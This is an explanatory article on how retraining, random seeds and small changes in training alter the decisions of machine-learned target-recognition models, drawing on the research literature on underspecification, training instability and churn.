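# "Change anything, change everything": how sensitive machine-learned weapon models are to small changes in training

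## What does "change anything, change everything" mean, and which weapons does it concern?

"Changing anything changes everything", or CACE, is a software engineering principle about programs built with machine learning, which derive their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The principle is that nobody can change one part of such a program in isolation. A new input, a different setting or a slightly different set of examples may shift the program's answers anywhere, including on cases that seem unrelated to the change. Engineers at Google stated the principle in 2014, in a paper about the cost of maintaining software.

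Armed forces now use machine learning to find and identify targets, and they have reasons to keep updating their models. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that an update may cause a model to make decisions nobody intended, so nobody can rely on the tests it passed before the update.

### How engineers train and test a model

Take a program that sorts aerial photographs into those that show a tank and those that do not. Engineers start from what Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, call a model structure: in effect, a very long formula with empty places for numbers. The numbers are the *parameters*, or weights. At the outset the computer fills them in at random. It then runs the formula on photographs that people have already labelled, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and works out for each parameter whether a nudge up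 or a nudge down would shrink the error. All the parameters move a little in the helpful direction, and the cycle starts again. With θ for the whole set of parameters and L(θ) for the error on the training data, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L points in the direction that increases the error fastest (hence the minus sign), and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. After enough steps, the engineers stop and keep the numbers they have at that point.

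People choose the learning rate, the size of the model and when to stop training. These choices are the *training settings*, or hyperparameters. The *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters and the order in which the photographs are used. Kuwajima and colleagues, who write about self-driving cars, want makers of safety-critical systems to record the settings and the seed so that others can reproduce the training.

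Engineers usually test a model by splitting their labelled data, training on one part and using the rest to measure how often the finished model is right. Kuwajima and colleagues see a weakness in this method, because both parts come from the same data set, and whether that set resembles the data the model will receive in operation is either unknown or assumed. A simpler limitation matters more for CACE. A test score applies only to the θ that was tested. *Retraining*, whether from scratch or from the current parameters, produces a different θ, which the old score does not measure. So does *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of data.

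### The origin in software maintenance

In the workshop paper "Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt" (2014), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning builds up technical debt unusually fast. Technical debt is an old software engineering metaphor for the later work that a programmer takes on by cutting corners now. Like a loan, it can be sensible, but it gathers interest. A team can build a learned system quickly and then find it difficult and expensive to maintain.

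One reason is what they call entanglement. In ordinary software, programmers separate components so that a change in one does not affect the rest, but machine learning mixes its inputs. Suppose a model uses *n* features, which are measured properties of its input. If the values of one feature start to follow a different pattern, the weights the model gives to the other *n* − 1 may change too. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. In *Machine Learning*, a commentary on the workshop paper, Colyer (2016) compares a model to "a giant mixing machine" and quotes the passage in which the engineers name this effect CACE.

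A small calculation makes the effect visible. Let a model estimate how tank-like an object is from two readings, heat (x₁) and outline (x₂), each of which equals the true value plus independent random noise. Say the true value has mean 0 and variance 1 across the training examples, and the noise in each reading has variance 0.5. Training that minimises the squared error then settles on the score 0.40x₁ + 0.40x₂. Now the heat sensor deteriorates, its noise variance rises to 2, and the engineers retrain. The best score becomes 0.14x₁ + 0.57x₂. Nothing about the outline reading has changed, yet its weight has risen by more than two fifths. An object with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1.0 used to score 0.48 and now scores 0.60. If the system flags everything above 0.5, the same object with the same readings has gone from ignored to flagged. (The retrained model is the better one on average, given the worse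 sensor. CACE is about answers moving, and they can move for good reasons.)

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, the fuller 2015 version of the paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, extends the principle beyond inputs to hyperparameters, data selection and sampling, the threshold at which training stops, and "essentially every other possible tweak".

The slogan is stronger than the sentences around it, in which Sculley and colleagues write that the other weights *may* all change. They do not measure how often this happens or by how much; the principle is a rule of thumb from people who had run such systems for years. Retraining could change every parameter and leave nearly every answer the same. The defensible reading of "everything" is therefore that no answer is guaranteed to survive a change, not that all the answers will differ. Even on this weaker reading, somebody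 has to check the answers after a change.

The paper itself is about cost. In one of its examples, a company keeps old product numbers alongside new ones as inputs to a model. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model turns out to have relied on them for some products. In another, an input signal has been slightly wrong for as long as the model has used it, and the model has adjusted to the error. If somebody then corrects the signal at its source without telling the people who maintain the model, the model's results get worse.

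Kuwajima and colleagues applied the idea to safety-critical systems, where failure can kill, and changed the wording slightly to "Change Anything Change Everything". Engineers can use a conventional machine's design specification to learn which part does which job, and therefore where to look after altering one. A trained model has no such specification, because its parameters came from the data and no engineer could have written them down beforehand, so engineers can't confine a change to one place. On their account, a change to a small part changes the whole model once it is retrained, and the system around the model then has to change to suit. They add that in a safety-critical system the worst case counts for more than the average. This makes the problem more serious than the nuisance it is for software engineers, because a retrained model can improve its average score and still get worse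 on the case that matters most.

### Who applied the phrase to weapons?

This is unclear, but the most likely candidate is Paddy Walker, a former British cavalry officer who studies autonomous weapons at the University of Buckingham. His doctoral thesis, *War Without Oversight; Challenges to the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Walker, 2019), describes the routines inside such a weapon as inter-dependent and "highly coupled", and connects this in particular with the weapon's "machine learning spine". That is close to CACE in substance, but the phrase itself appears in neither the thesis's abstract nor *Book Review*, Hamilton and Wood's account of Walker's 2025 book of the same main title, so neither text justifies crediting him with it.

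In June 2023, Walker told a House of Lords inquiry that the statistical models behind such weapons are "incredibly fragile" (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The problems he listed were missing, duplicated, contradictory and obsolete data. These are faults in the data a model receives, and he did not connect them with retraining.

Another witness at the same session, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, said that a weapon that went on learning its target profiles after deployment would "straightforwardly be incompatible" with effective control by its operator, because the operator would no longer know what would make it fire. The CACE worry applies most directly to such a weapon, since its model would keep changing with no engineer involved and no test of each new version. Moyes was not sure, however, that any existing weapon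 clearly fell outside human control.

### Rule-based weapons and learned ones

Weapons that fire without a person approving each shot have existed for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names four American and foreign systems: the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles; the US Navy's Aegis combat system; the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles; and Harpy-class munitions, which circle over an area and dive on radars they detect. The Hoover Institution (2025) lists the Patriot and the Navy's close-in guns among the older systems still in service.

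These weapons work by rules. Moyes told the Lords that a missile-defence system monitors an area of sky and responds when a radar signature matches a programmed profile. ARI describes the logic of Aegis and Patriot as IF-THEN statements, so the same input gives the same output and engineers can trace why. An engineer who raises a speed threshold in such a program can list the other rules that use it.

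Rules that people can read are not necessarily good rules. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who also gave evidence to the Lords, pointed out that a munition that homes on anti-aircraft radar would attack one on a hospital roof, and the Patriot has also had fatal accidents. Conventional software can also behave unexpectedly after a change. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. The difference between conventional software and trained models is therefore one of degree, but it is large, because an investigator can go through old code line by line and find the fault but cannot read a trained model's parameters in a comparable way.

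The best-documented learned function in use in 2026 is target recognition. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, uses trained models to pick out objects of interest in drone footage faster than analysts can, and people then decide what to do about them. ARI also cites press reports that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, ran inside the Maven system during the 2026 war with Iran. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists other deployed systems, including drones, uncrewed boats and submarines, and platforms that help with targeting in real time. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), many of the newer machine-learning weapons had their first real use in Ukraine.

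There is less evidence that a learned model has chosen targets entirely on its own. Sharkey told the Lords that the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov had openly tested a targeting system that learns its targets and fires on them, and that the company advertised the KUB-BLA and Lancet drones as carrying such systems. He believed that the Turkish Kargu-2 had been tested in a fully autonomous mode, but said there was no real evidence yet.

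CACE applies whether a model controls a weapon or only informs its operators. A machine-learned weapon model is any trained model whose output helps a weapon or its operators to detect, identify, select or engage targets, so Maven qualifies even though it doesn't fire anything. If an update changes which vehicles Maven picks out, the analysts see a different list. Much of the campaigning literature, by contrast, concerns weapons with no human involvement, and Hamilton and Wood fault Walker's book for concentrating on these at the expense of the narrower functions that armies are adopting now.

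How often the model changes matters more. CACE doesn't apply to a model that nobody ever retrains, though such a model may fail badly in other ways. Few armies seem likely to want one. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, calls for systems that soldiers can modify between engagements, including by retraining. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020), a law article, describes machine learning as improving through use and user feedback as well as through training. Where a military system relies on a commercial model such as Claude, the supplier may change the model. Sculley and colleagues warned of this arrangement, in which one system takes its input from another learned model that somebody else updates. Their remedy was to use a frozen copy until the new version had passed its checks,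 which meant working with a stale model in the meantime.

### Three kinds of brittleness

Writers on military AI often call trained models brittle, and they use the word for three different failures. Here, f_θ(x) is the answer that a model with parameters θ gives to an input x.

Sometimes θ stays the same and somebody fools the model by making a small change to x, producing an *altered input*. Kuwajima and colleagues describe image-recognition models that misread pictures with high confidence when the pictures contain added noise too slight for a person to notice. The title of Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini's (2022) article on autonomous weapons, *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, comes from an error of this sort. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* also warns of "chaotic changes in response to small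 input variations".

A *new environment* can also make a fixed model fail. θ again stays the same, but the inputs as a whole differ from the training data, even though nobody has manipulated them. Engineers call this distribution shift. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a targeting model that was right perhaps 25 percent of the time. To explain the failure, the article cites the researcher and former naval aviator Missy Cummings, who calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

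The remaining case, *changed training*, is the only one of these failures that is CACE. A change in training turns the parameters θ into θ′, so f_θ′(x) may differ from f_θ(x) even when the input x is identical and the environment is the one the engineers planned for. One cause is underspecification, which means that many different parameter settings can fit the same data about equally well.

An argument about updates needs evidence of sensitivity to changed training, but the literature on weapons often cites the other two problems instead. ARI's case for brittleness, for instance, rests mainly on new environments and on adversaries who tamper with inputs, though it also lists data poisoning, a deliberate form of changed training in which an enemy corrupts the training data. The original wording may have encouraged the mix-up, since Sculley and colleagues begin with a change in the "input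 distribution", which sounds like a new environment. They then describe how the weights shift when the model is trained on the changed inputs, whether in one batch or continuously.

Evidence about one of these failures does not carry over to another. An engineer can't learn from a photograph that fools a fixed model whether next month's version will give different results on ordinary photographs. Two versions could also give the same results on every photograph and both be fooled by the same trick.

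In practice the two failures are linked, because developers usually fix a model that fails somewhere new by retraining it. The article on the Air Force model notes that developers of driverless cars collect more data and train again. Military developers find this harder, since they may have a great deal of satellite or drone imagery and very little other data, but their remedy is the same. Each retraining replaces θ with θ′. An army that retrains its model every time the battlefield changes is therefore treating one kind of brittleness by exposing itself to another, and it does so most often when it has the least time for testing.

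## How does a small change in training produce a different model?

Training fits all the parameters jointly, so the best value of any one depends on the others. In the heat-and-outline example, shifting the weight of the outline reading took a large change in the heat sensor. When two inputs carry almost the same information, a tiny change can move the weights much further.

### Two sensors that nearly agree

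Suppose an infrared sensor and an ordinary camera each score an object, giving about +1 for a tank and about −1 for anything else. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the infrared score and x₂ the camera score, and reports a tank when the result is above zero. Half of the training objects are tanks, labeled y = +1, and the rest are labeled y = −1.

Say the infrared score always equals the label, while the camera score is off by a slight random error e, so that x₁ = y and x₂ = y + e. The model's error on an object is then

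w₁y + w₂(y + e) − y = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)y + w₂e

Because e varies independently of y, this is zero for every object only if w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1. Least-squares training, which minimises the average squared error, therefore gives the weights (1, 0), and the model does not use the camera. If the slight error is moved from the camera to the infrared sensor and the model is fitted again, the same algebra gives (0, 1), and the model uses only the camera.

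It doesn't matter how slight the error is. For the original readings, the least-squares weight on the camera is

w₂ = average of (e × label) / variance of e

and the small number at the bottom causes the trouble. Take 10,000 training objects and let the camera's error always be either +0.01 or −0.01, so that its variance is 0.0001. If the errors are unrelated to the labels, the average on top is zero and so is w₂. Now somebody mislabels 50 objects, half a percent of the total, and they happen to be objects on which the camera erred towards the wrong class. Each mistake adds 0.02 to the sum, the average rises to 0.0001, and w₂ goes from 0 to 1 while w₁ drops from 1 to −0.01. (That is the worst case. Fifty mistakes spread at random would mostly cancel out, and would typically move w₂ by about 0.14.)

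Model A has weights (1, 0) and model B has weights (0, 1). A's output minus B's output is always x₁ − x₂, so the models' outputs differ by exactly as much as the two sensor readings do. A tank under netting that hides its shape but not its heat might produce the readings (1, −1). Model A then outputs +1 and reports a tank, while model B outputs −1 and does not.

Near-duplicate inputs are common in practice. Sculley and colleagues list them among the maintenance problems of learned systems. When two features are strongly correlated but only one has a direct causal link to the answer, many training methods credit both equally or pick the wrong one. The system then breaks if the correlation changes.

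### Why an ordinary test misses the difference

When engineers test A and B on held-out objects from the original source, both models classify every object correctly. A makes no error, and B's score is off by 0.01, which is too little to change a classification. A larger test set of the same kind would not expose a problem, because it would still contain no object on which the sensors disagree.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave a general account of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A model's risk is its expected error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with similar risk. Selecting models by risk alone doesn't favor the ones that also behave well on data from other distributions. Choices that engineers make for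 convenience, such as the random seed or the learning rate schedule, may then determine which model the procedure returns.

The two sensors show how the seed can do this. If their readings are identical in training, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and even (7, −6), which would turn the readings (1, −1) into a score of 13. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Weights that start at (0.9, −0.1) therefore end at (1, 0), while weights that start at (−0.1, 0.9) end at (0, 1).

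D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which a model learns the wrong behaviour because that behaviour scores well on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Two models trained in the same way on those pictures would probably share the defect. Underspecified models can fail in different ways, so examining one may reveal little about another.

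D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. An infectious period of 10 days with β = 0.2 and one of 2.5 days with β = 0.5 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. By the standard formula for this model, about 15 percent of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 2 percent in the second. They found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure, and that forecasts could differ by orders of magnitude.

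D'Amour and colleagues also found a real counterpart to the two sensors in genetics. Models that predict a patient's traits from DNA draw on clusters of genetic variants that almost always occur together, so researchers usually keep one variant from each cluster. They built 1,000 such models of eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants, and trained them on mostly British patients. The models did about equally well on other British patients, but their performance varied far more on non-British patients. A model's rank on one group was only weakly correlated with its rank on the other (0.135).

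Neural networks, the usual choice for recognising images, often have more parameters than training examples, so the data cannot determine the value of every parameter. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network mathematically. Two versions that differed only in their random starting weights had the same error on ordinary data. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one version, roughly tripled that version's error but hardly affected the other.

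### How training magnifies a small difference

Underspecification means that many end points are available. It does not explain how two runs that start almost together arrive at different ones. For that, let one run have the parameters θ and the other θ + d, where d is a tiny difference, and give both the same next step of gradient descent:

θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ)

θ + d becomes θ + d − η∇L(θ + d)

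When d is small, ∇L(θ + d) is approximately ∇L(θ) + Hd. Here H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the error and so describes how the slope changes from place to place. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

d_next = (I − ηH)d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Along a direction in which the error surface has curvature a, each step therefore multiplies the difference by 1 − ηa. With a learning rate η of 0.1, this gives:

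| Curvature a | Factor per step | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | halves |
| 0 | 1 | stays the same |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | grows by 1 percent |
| 21 | −1.1 | grows by 10 percent and changes sign |

A difference between two runs grows where the surface curves downward, as on top of a ridge, because neighbouring runs move down opposite sides. It also grows where the surface curves upward so steeply that the curvature a exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots the valley floor and lands higher on the far side. If the difference grows by 1 percent per step, it becomes about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, so two runs that begin a millionth apart end up about 0.02 apart.

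*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) works through the overshooting case. In a bowl whose steepest curvature is 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies a difference in that direction by −0.8 at each step, and the run settles. A rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, and the run diverges. When Cohen and colleagues trained real networks on all the data at every step, the steepest curvature tended to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay near that value, while the error kept falling over the long run. The factor in the steepest direction is then close to −1, so a difference in that direction barely shrinks. Their results were less clear for ordinary training, which uses a small batch of examples at each step.

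The formula covers one step, and H changes from step to step. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) calculated the combined effect of a whole training run for a network small enough to allow it, with 4,810 parameters and trained on handwritten digits. Training magnified differences in the starting parameters along about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude, shrank them along about 750, and left them almost unchanged along roughly 3,000. Differences along those 3,000 directions had virtually no effect on the network's answers to ordinary test digits, but they did affect its answers to white noise and to digits with inverted colours. As in the two-sensor problem, the ordinary data do not constrain these directions, so differences from the random start survive training and affect the answers only on unusual inputs.

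In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this sensitivity in a larger image-recognition network. They trained two copies with the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and exactly repeatable arithmetic, and confirmed that the copies came out identical. Changing a single weight in one copy at the start of training was enough to make the two reach different solutions, even though the change was smaller than the noise that computer hardware normally introduces.

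Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between their copies grew more slowly than exponentially, although the formula allows exponential growth. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, a 2024 paper, seems to report the opposite. Its runs started within 10⁻⁸ of each other at a large learning rate and had a positive Lyapunov exponent of about 0.33, the standard sign of exponential divergence. The two results may be compatible, since exponential growth from a tiny difference has to stop once the difference is no longer tiny, but Kwok and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. The figure of 21,000 is best taken as an illustration of what compounding can do, not as a forecast for any real network.

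Lowering the learning rate brings every factor closer to 1, which seems likely to reduce sensitivity but can also slow training. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the starting point was most widespread at the learning rates at which networks trained fastest.

### When the outcome settles

The sensitivity fades quickly. Kwok and colleagues found that the same nudges had much less effect once the network was 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only a nudge of about a tenth of the network's initial size made a difference. This is probably because, in the formula, no factor is larger than 1 in size in a valley where no direction curves downward, or upward more steeply than 2/η. Engineers also usually cut the learning rate towards the end, which moves every factor towards 1, so the remaining difference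 neither grows nor shrinks much.

To find out when in training a network's outcome is determined, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with the examples in different random orders. They then measured the error of blends of the two finished networks, with parameters αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B for α between 0 and 1. These blends lie on the straight line between the two networks. The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, meaning that they are in the same low-error region.

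When Frankle and colleagues copied the network at the very start, the blends did no better than random guessing for all but the smallest network. Copies made slightly later had no barrier between them. The barrier disappeared after 3 percent of training for ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, and after 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50. Late copies have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the experiment on two of the smaller networks, training the copies for a full-length run after the split, and got the same result. From early in training, the order of the examples no longer affects which region the network ends up in.

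A small change in training may still affect decisions even when there is no barrier between the resulting models. Models A and B have no barrier between them, because every blend of their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), adds up to 1 and so fits the data almost perfectly. But they give opposite answers to the readings (1, −1). A barrier is measured as an average over ordinary data, and two networks can have the same average error but be wrong about different objects. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with no barrier between them differed somewhat in their internal representations.

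According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight low-error path usually appears between two networks when they shared the early part of their training or when the internal units of one have been rearranged to match the other. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the effect of splitting a network at different times. For late splits, the error hardly varied along the line, but the curvature still did. The paper treats this variation in curvature as another kind of barrier, which matters more as training goes on.

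When a weapon model is updated, its sensitivity to small changes depends on where the retraining starts. Retraining from scratch repeats the sensitive early phase, while fine-tuning mostly avoids it. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned well-trained image networks on a related set of pictures, nudges of up to 1 percent of the initial size produced almost no barrier. But more prior training did not always help. On two of the five language tasks they tried, the most heavily trained version of the language model BERT was the least stable. One image model that had already been through an extra round of fine-tuning had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it. That is a single comparison, but it is a concern for an army that plans to fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

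### Different parameters, same decisions

A model with new parameters can still make the same decisions. Each unit in a layer of a neural network adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result with an outgoing weight. If two units in a layer are swapped along with all their weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts n! equivalent orderings for a layer of n units, or about 10⁸⁹ for 64 units.

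A network's weights can also vary continuously without changing its outputs. Many networks use the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on the output, since 3·max(0, 2x) = 1.5·max(0, 4x) for every x. An engineer comparing the weights of two such networks could find them all different, even though the networks give the same output for every input.

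These symmetries preserve the outputs for every possible input. Many more changes to the parameters are possible if the outputs have to stay the same only on a particular set of data. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for large regions around a trained network in which the parameters can change while the outputs on 10,000 images of digits stay the same. In one network, the parameters could typically move about 300 times as far in directions within such a region as in a random direction before the outputs changed noticeably. The share of such directions grew with the network's width, from 7 percent of the second layer's parameters at 32 units per layer to 88 percent at 256. The share shrank with depth. In networks with 128 units per layer, it fell from 80 percent in the second layer with two hidden layers to zero with five.

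Lanzillotta and Hofmann also found that most harmless directions stay harmless on unfamiliar images. Even on pure noise, about 99 percent or more of those in the second and third layers did. But Belrose and Scherlis found that directions with no effect on ordinary digits did matter on noise. A plausible explanation is that the two teams looked at different parts of a network. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's figures are for deeper layers, whereas most of the parameters in Belrose and Scherlis's network connect directly to pixels. A weight attached to a pixel that is blank in nearly every digit has no effect until noise fills that pixel.

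Two runs that end with different parameters could, in principle, have produced the same model with its units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by reordering the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. If order were the only difference, the barrier between the copies should have fallen, but it did not. The copies' internal representations also differed. Kwok and colleagues cannot rule out that a better matching method exists, but they conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions. Comparing parameters does not show how much the models' decisions differ. That requires running both models on the same inputs and comparing their answers, and the inputs should include some on which the models could plausibly give different answers.

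### Effects on other components

A weapon's targeting software may contain several models in a chain. For example, one might estimate distance, another find vehicles and a third rank them. When one model changes, the models after it receive different inputs, even if those models have not changed and the sensors are viewing the same scene.

Improving one model can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose one model overestimates every distance by 10 metres, another underestimates it by 10, and the system takes the average, which is correct. If engineers correct the first model, the average becomes 5 metres too short. Retraining the parts of the system that use the average would fix this particular error, because it is constant.

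Improving one model can make others that use its output worse, even after they are retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a system of the kind used in self-driving cars. One model estimated depth from a pair of cameras, and separate models used its output to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the depth model with one that lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors on its output. The score of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75 (higher is better). One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, while another's barely changed. The car detector would have scored 68.06 with perfect depth data, so better depth estimates could in principle have helped. But the new depth model was more accurate close up and less accurate far away, where most of the cars were.

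The pedestrian result had a different cause. Wu and colleagues scored those detectors only on people within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. But the detectors had trained on people at all distances, and the noisier data on distant people seems to have made them worse at detecting near ones. When Wu and colleagues left the distant people out of the training data, the better depth model led to better detection, and the detector whose score had fallen most improved from 30.53 to 34.20. Nobody could have predicted either result from the depth model's own test score.

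*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes a similar failure in a system that captions photographs. In its example, an object detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear in glasses on a keyboard. Correcting the list by hand made the caption worse: it now described a person in glasses holding the bear, although the list included no person. This probably happened because the system's language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

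Sculley and colleagues describe two habits that make such effects more likely. One is to build a small correction model on top of an existing model, as an army might do to adapt a purchased detector to desert terrain. The correction is fitted to the original model's mistakes, so improving the original can make the combination worse, and after a few layers of corrections no single part can be improved without damaging the whole. The other is to use a model's output without telling the people who maintain it. If a second unit's software uses a detector's confidence scores to decide where to send drones, an update to the detector may redirect the drones, and the engineers who tested the update would not have known to check for that.

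## How much do models differ when only chance settings change?

A model retrained on the same data with the same training settings but a new random seed will still give different outputs for some inputs. An update that retrains from scratch usually makes new random draws too, so differences of this size appear even if the intended change has no effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes a language-model project, compares retraining with only a new seed to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

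### Churn and negative flips

Churn is the share of cases on which two models give different answers. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, introduced the measure in 2016 for teams that keep releasing new versions of a model. For models A and B,

churn(A, B) = share of inputs x for which A(x) ≠ B(x)

Some of the changed answers are improvements. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of test cases that are negative flips.

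Suppose an old model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and its replacement classifies 9,100 correctly. Many combinations of fixed errors and new errors could produce this gain. The new model may have fixed 100 errors and made no new ones, or it may have fixed 600 and made 500 new ones. If the only possible answers are "tank" and "no tank", churn (the share of images on which the two models give different answers) is 1 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second.

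The error rates of the two models, e_old and e_new, limit how large or small churn can be:

|e_old − e_new| ≤ churn ≤ e_old + e_new

The lower limit holds because accuracy can't move by one percentage point unless at least 1 percent of the answers change. The upper limit holds because two models can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong. In the example the error rates are 10 and 9 percent, so churn can lie anywhere from 1 to 19 percent. At 19 percent, the new model repairs all 1,000 old errors and makes 900 new ones. (The limits also hold when there are more than two possible answers. Churn then includes cases that both models get wrong in different ways, such as a truck that one labels a bus and the other a tank.)

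Cormier and colleagues use the same two accuracies to show that churn makes an improvement harder to prove. With churn of 1 percent, every changed answer is a repair, and ten labelled examples are enough for a statistically significant result. With churn of 19 percent, a changed answer has only a 10 in 19 chance of being a repair, and a significant result requires labelling almost 1,000 of them. Measuring churn takes no labels, only a comparison of two sets of answers. An army could measure it on raw drone footage, but would need labels to find the negative flips.

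### Changing one weight by one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tried to find out which chance element of training makes runs differ. They trained a small image-recognition network, ResNet-14, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each chance element, they trained 100 networks, varying that element and holding the others fixed. The networks were right about 90 percent of the time, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. Yet two networks gave different answers to an average of 10.5 to 10.7 percent of the test pictures, whether the starting weights, the order of the pictures, the random cropping and flipping, or all of these varied.

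Another chance element was in cuDNN, the low-level software library that runs on the graphics processor. It is faster when its arithmetic doesn't have to be exactly repeatable. In one check, the resulting randomness changed the output of a single operation by 0.003 percent. This randomness alone produced churn of 10.5 percent. No seed controls it, and engineers can only switch it off, which slows the operations by roughly 15 percent. So recording the settings and the seed, as Kuwajima and colleagues recommend, is not enough to reproduce the model.

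Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They altered one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In the first pair of networks they compared, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, after 500 passes, the gap had shrunk to about a tenth of a point. They repeated this with 100 networks, altering a random weight each time. Churn was 10.6 percent, compared with 10.7 percent when every chance element varied.

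The pattern was similar on other tasks. On ImageNet, a much larger picture collection, a one-bit change gave churn of 20.6 percent and full randomness gave 20.7 percent. For a small language model, the figures were 17.7 and 17.4 percent. On handwritten digits, which the networks classified with 99 percent accuracy, they were only 0.30 and 0.56 percent. In linear models, a one-bit change altered no answers, because the error surface of such a model has only one low point and training ends there wherever it starts. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

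Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found that after a long training run, multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 caused nearly as much churn as using entirely different seeds (5.14 percent against 5.19 percent). After short runs, changing the single weight caused clearly less churn than a new seed, so such a small change seems to need longer training to reach its full effect.

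Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with those of Kwok and colleagues, who found that a nudge had much less effect once training was 0.5 percent complete. Summers and Dinneen kept the first 50 of 500 training passes exactly repeatable and allowed randomness only after that, yet the accuracy of the finished networks varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start. The results may conflict because the two teams measured different things. Kwok and colleagues nudged a network once and checked whether it still ended up in the same low-error region, whereas Summers and Dinneen allowed randomness at every later step and compared test scores. Networks in the same region can still give different outputs, as the two-sensor models did.

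Kwok and colleagues also tried to remove the early sensitivity by choosing better training settings. Larger batches of examples and a slower initial rise in the learning rate helped, and a wider network with fewer layers helped most. But even a wide network with the slower rise reached a different region if they nudged it at the very beginning of training.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

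Two networks can disagree about a tenth of the test pictures and still be equally good at every kind of picture. To look for differences in ability, researchers use stress tests, with data chosen to differ from the training data in a way that matters in use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely helped predict its score on the pixelated pictures.

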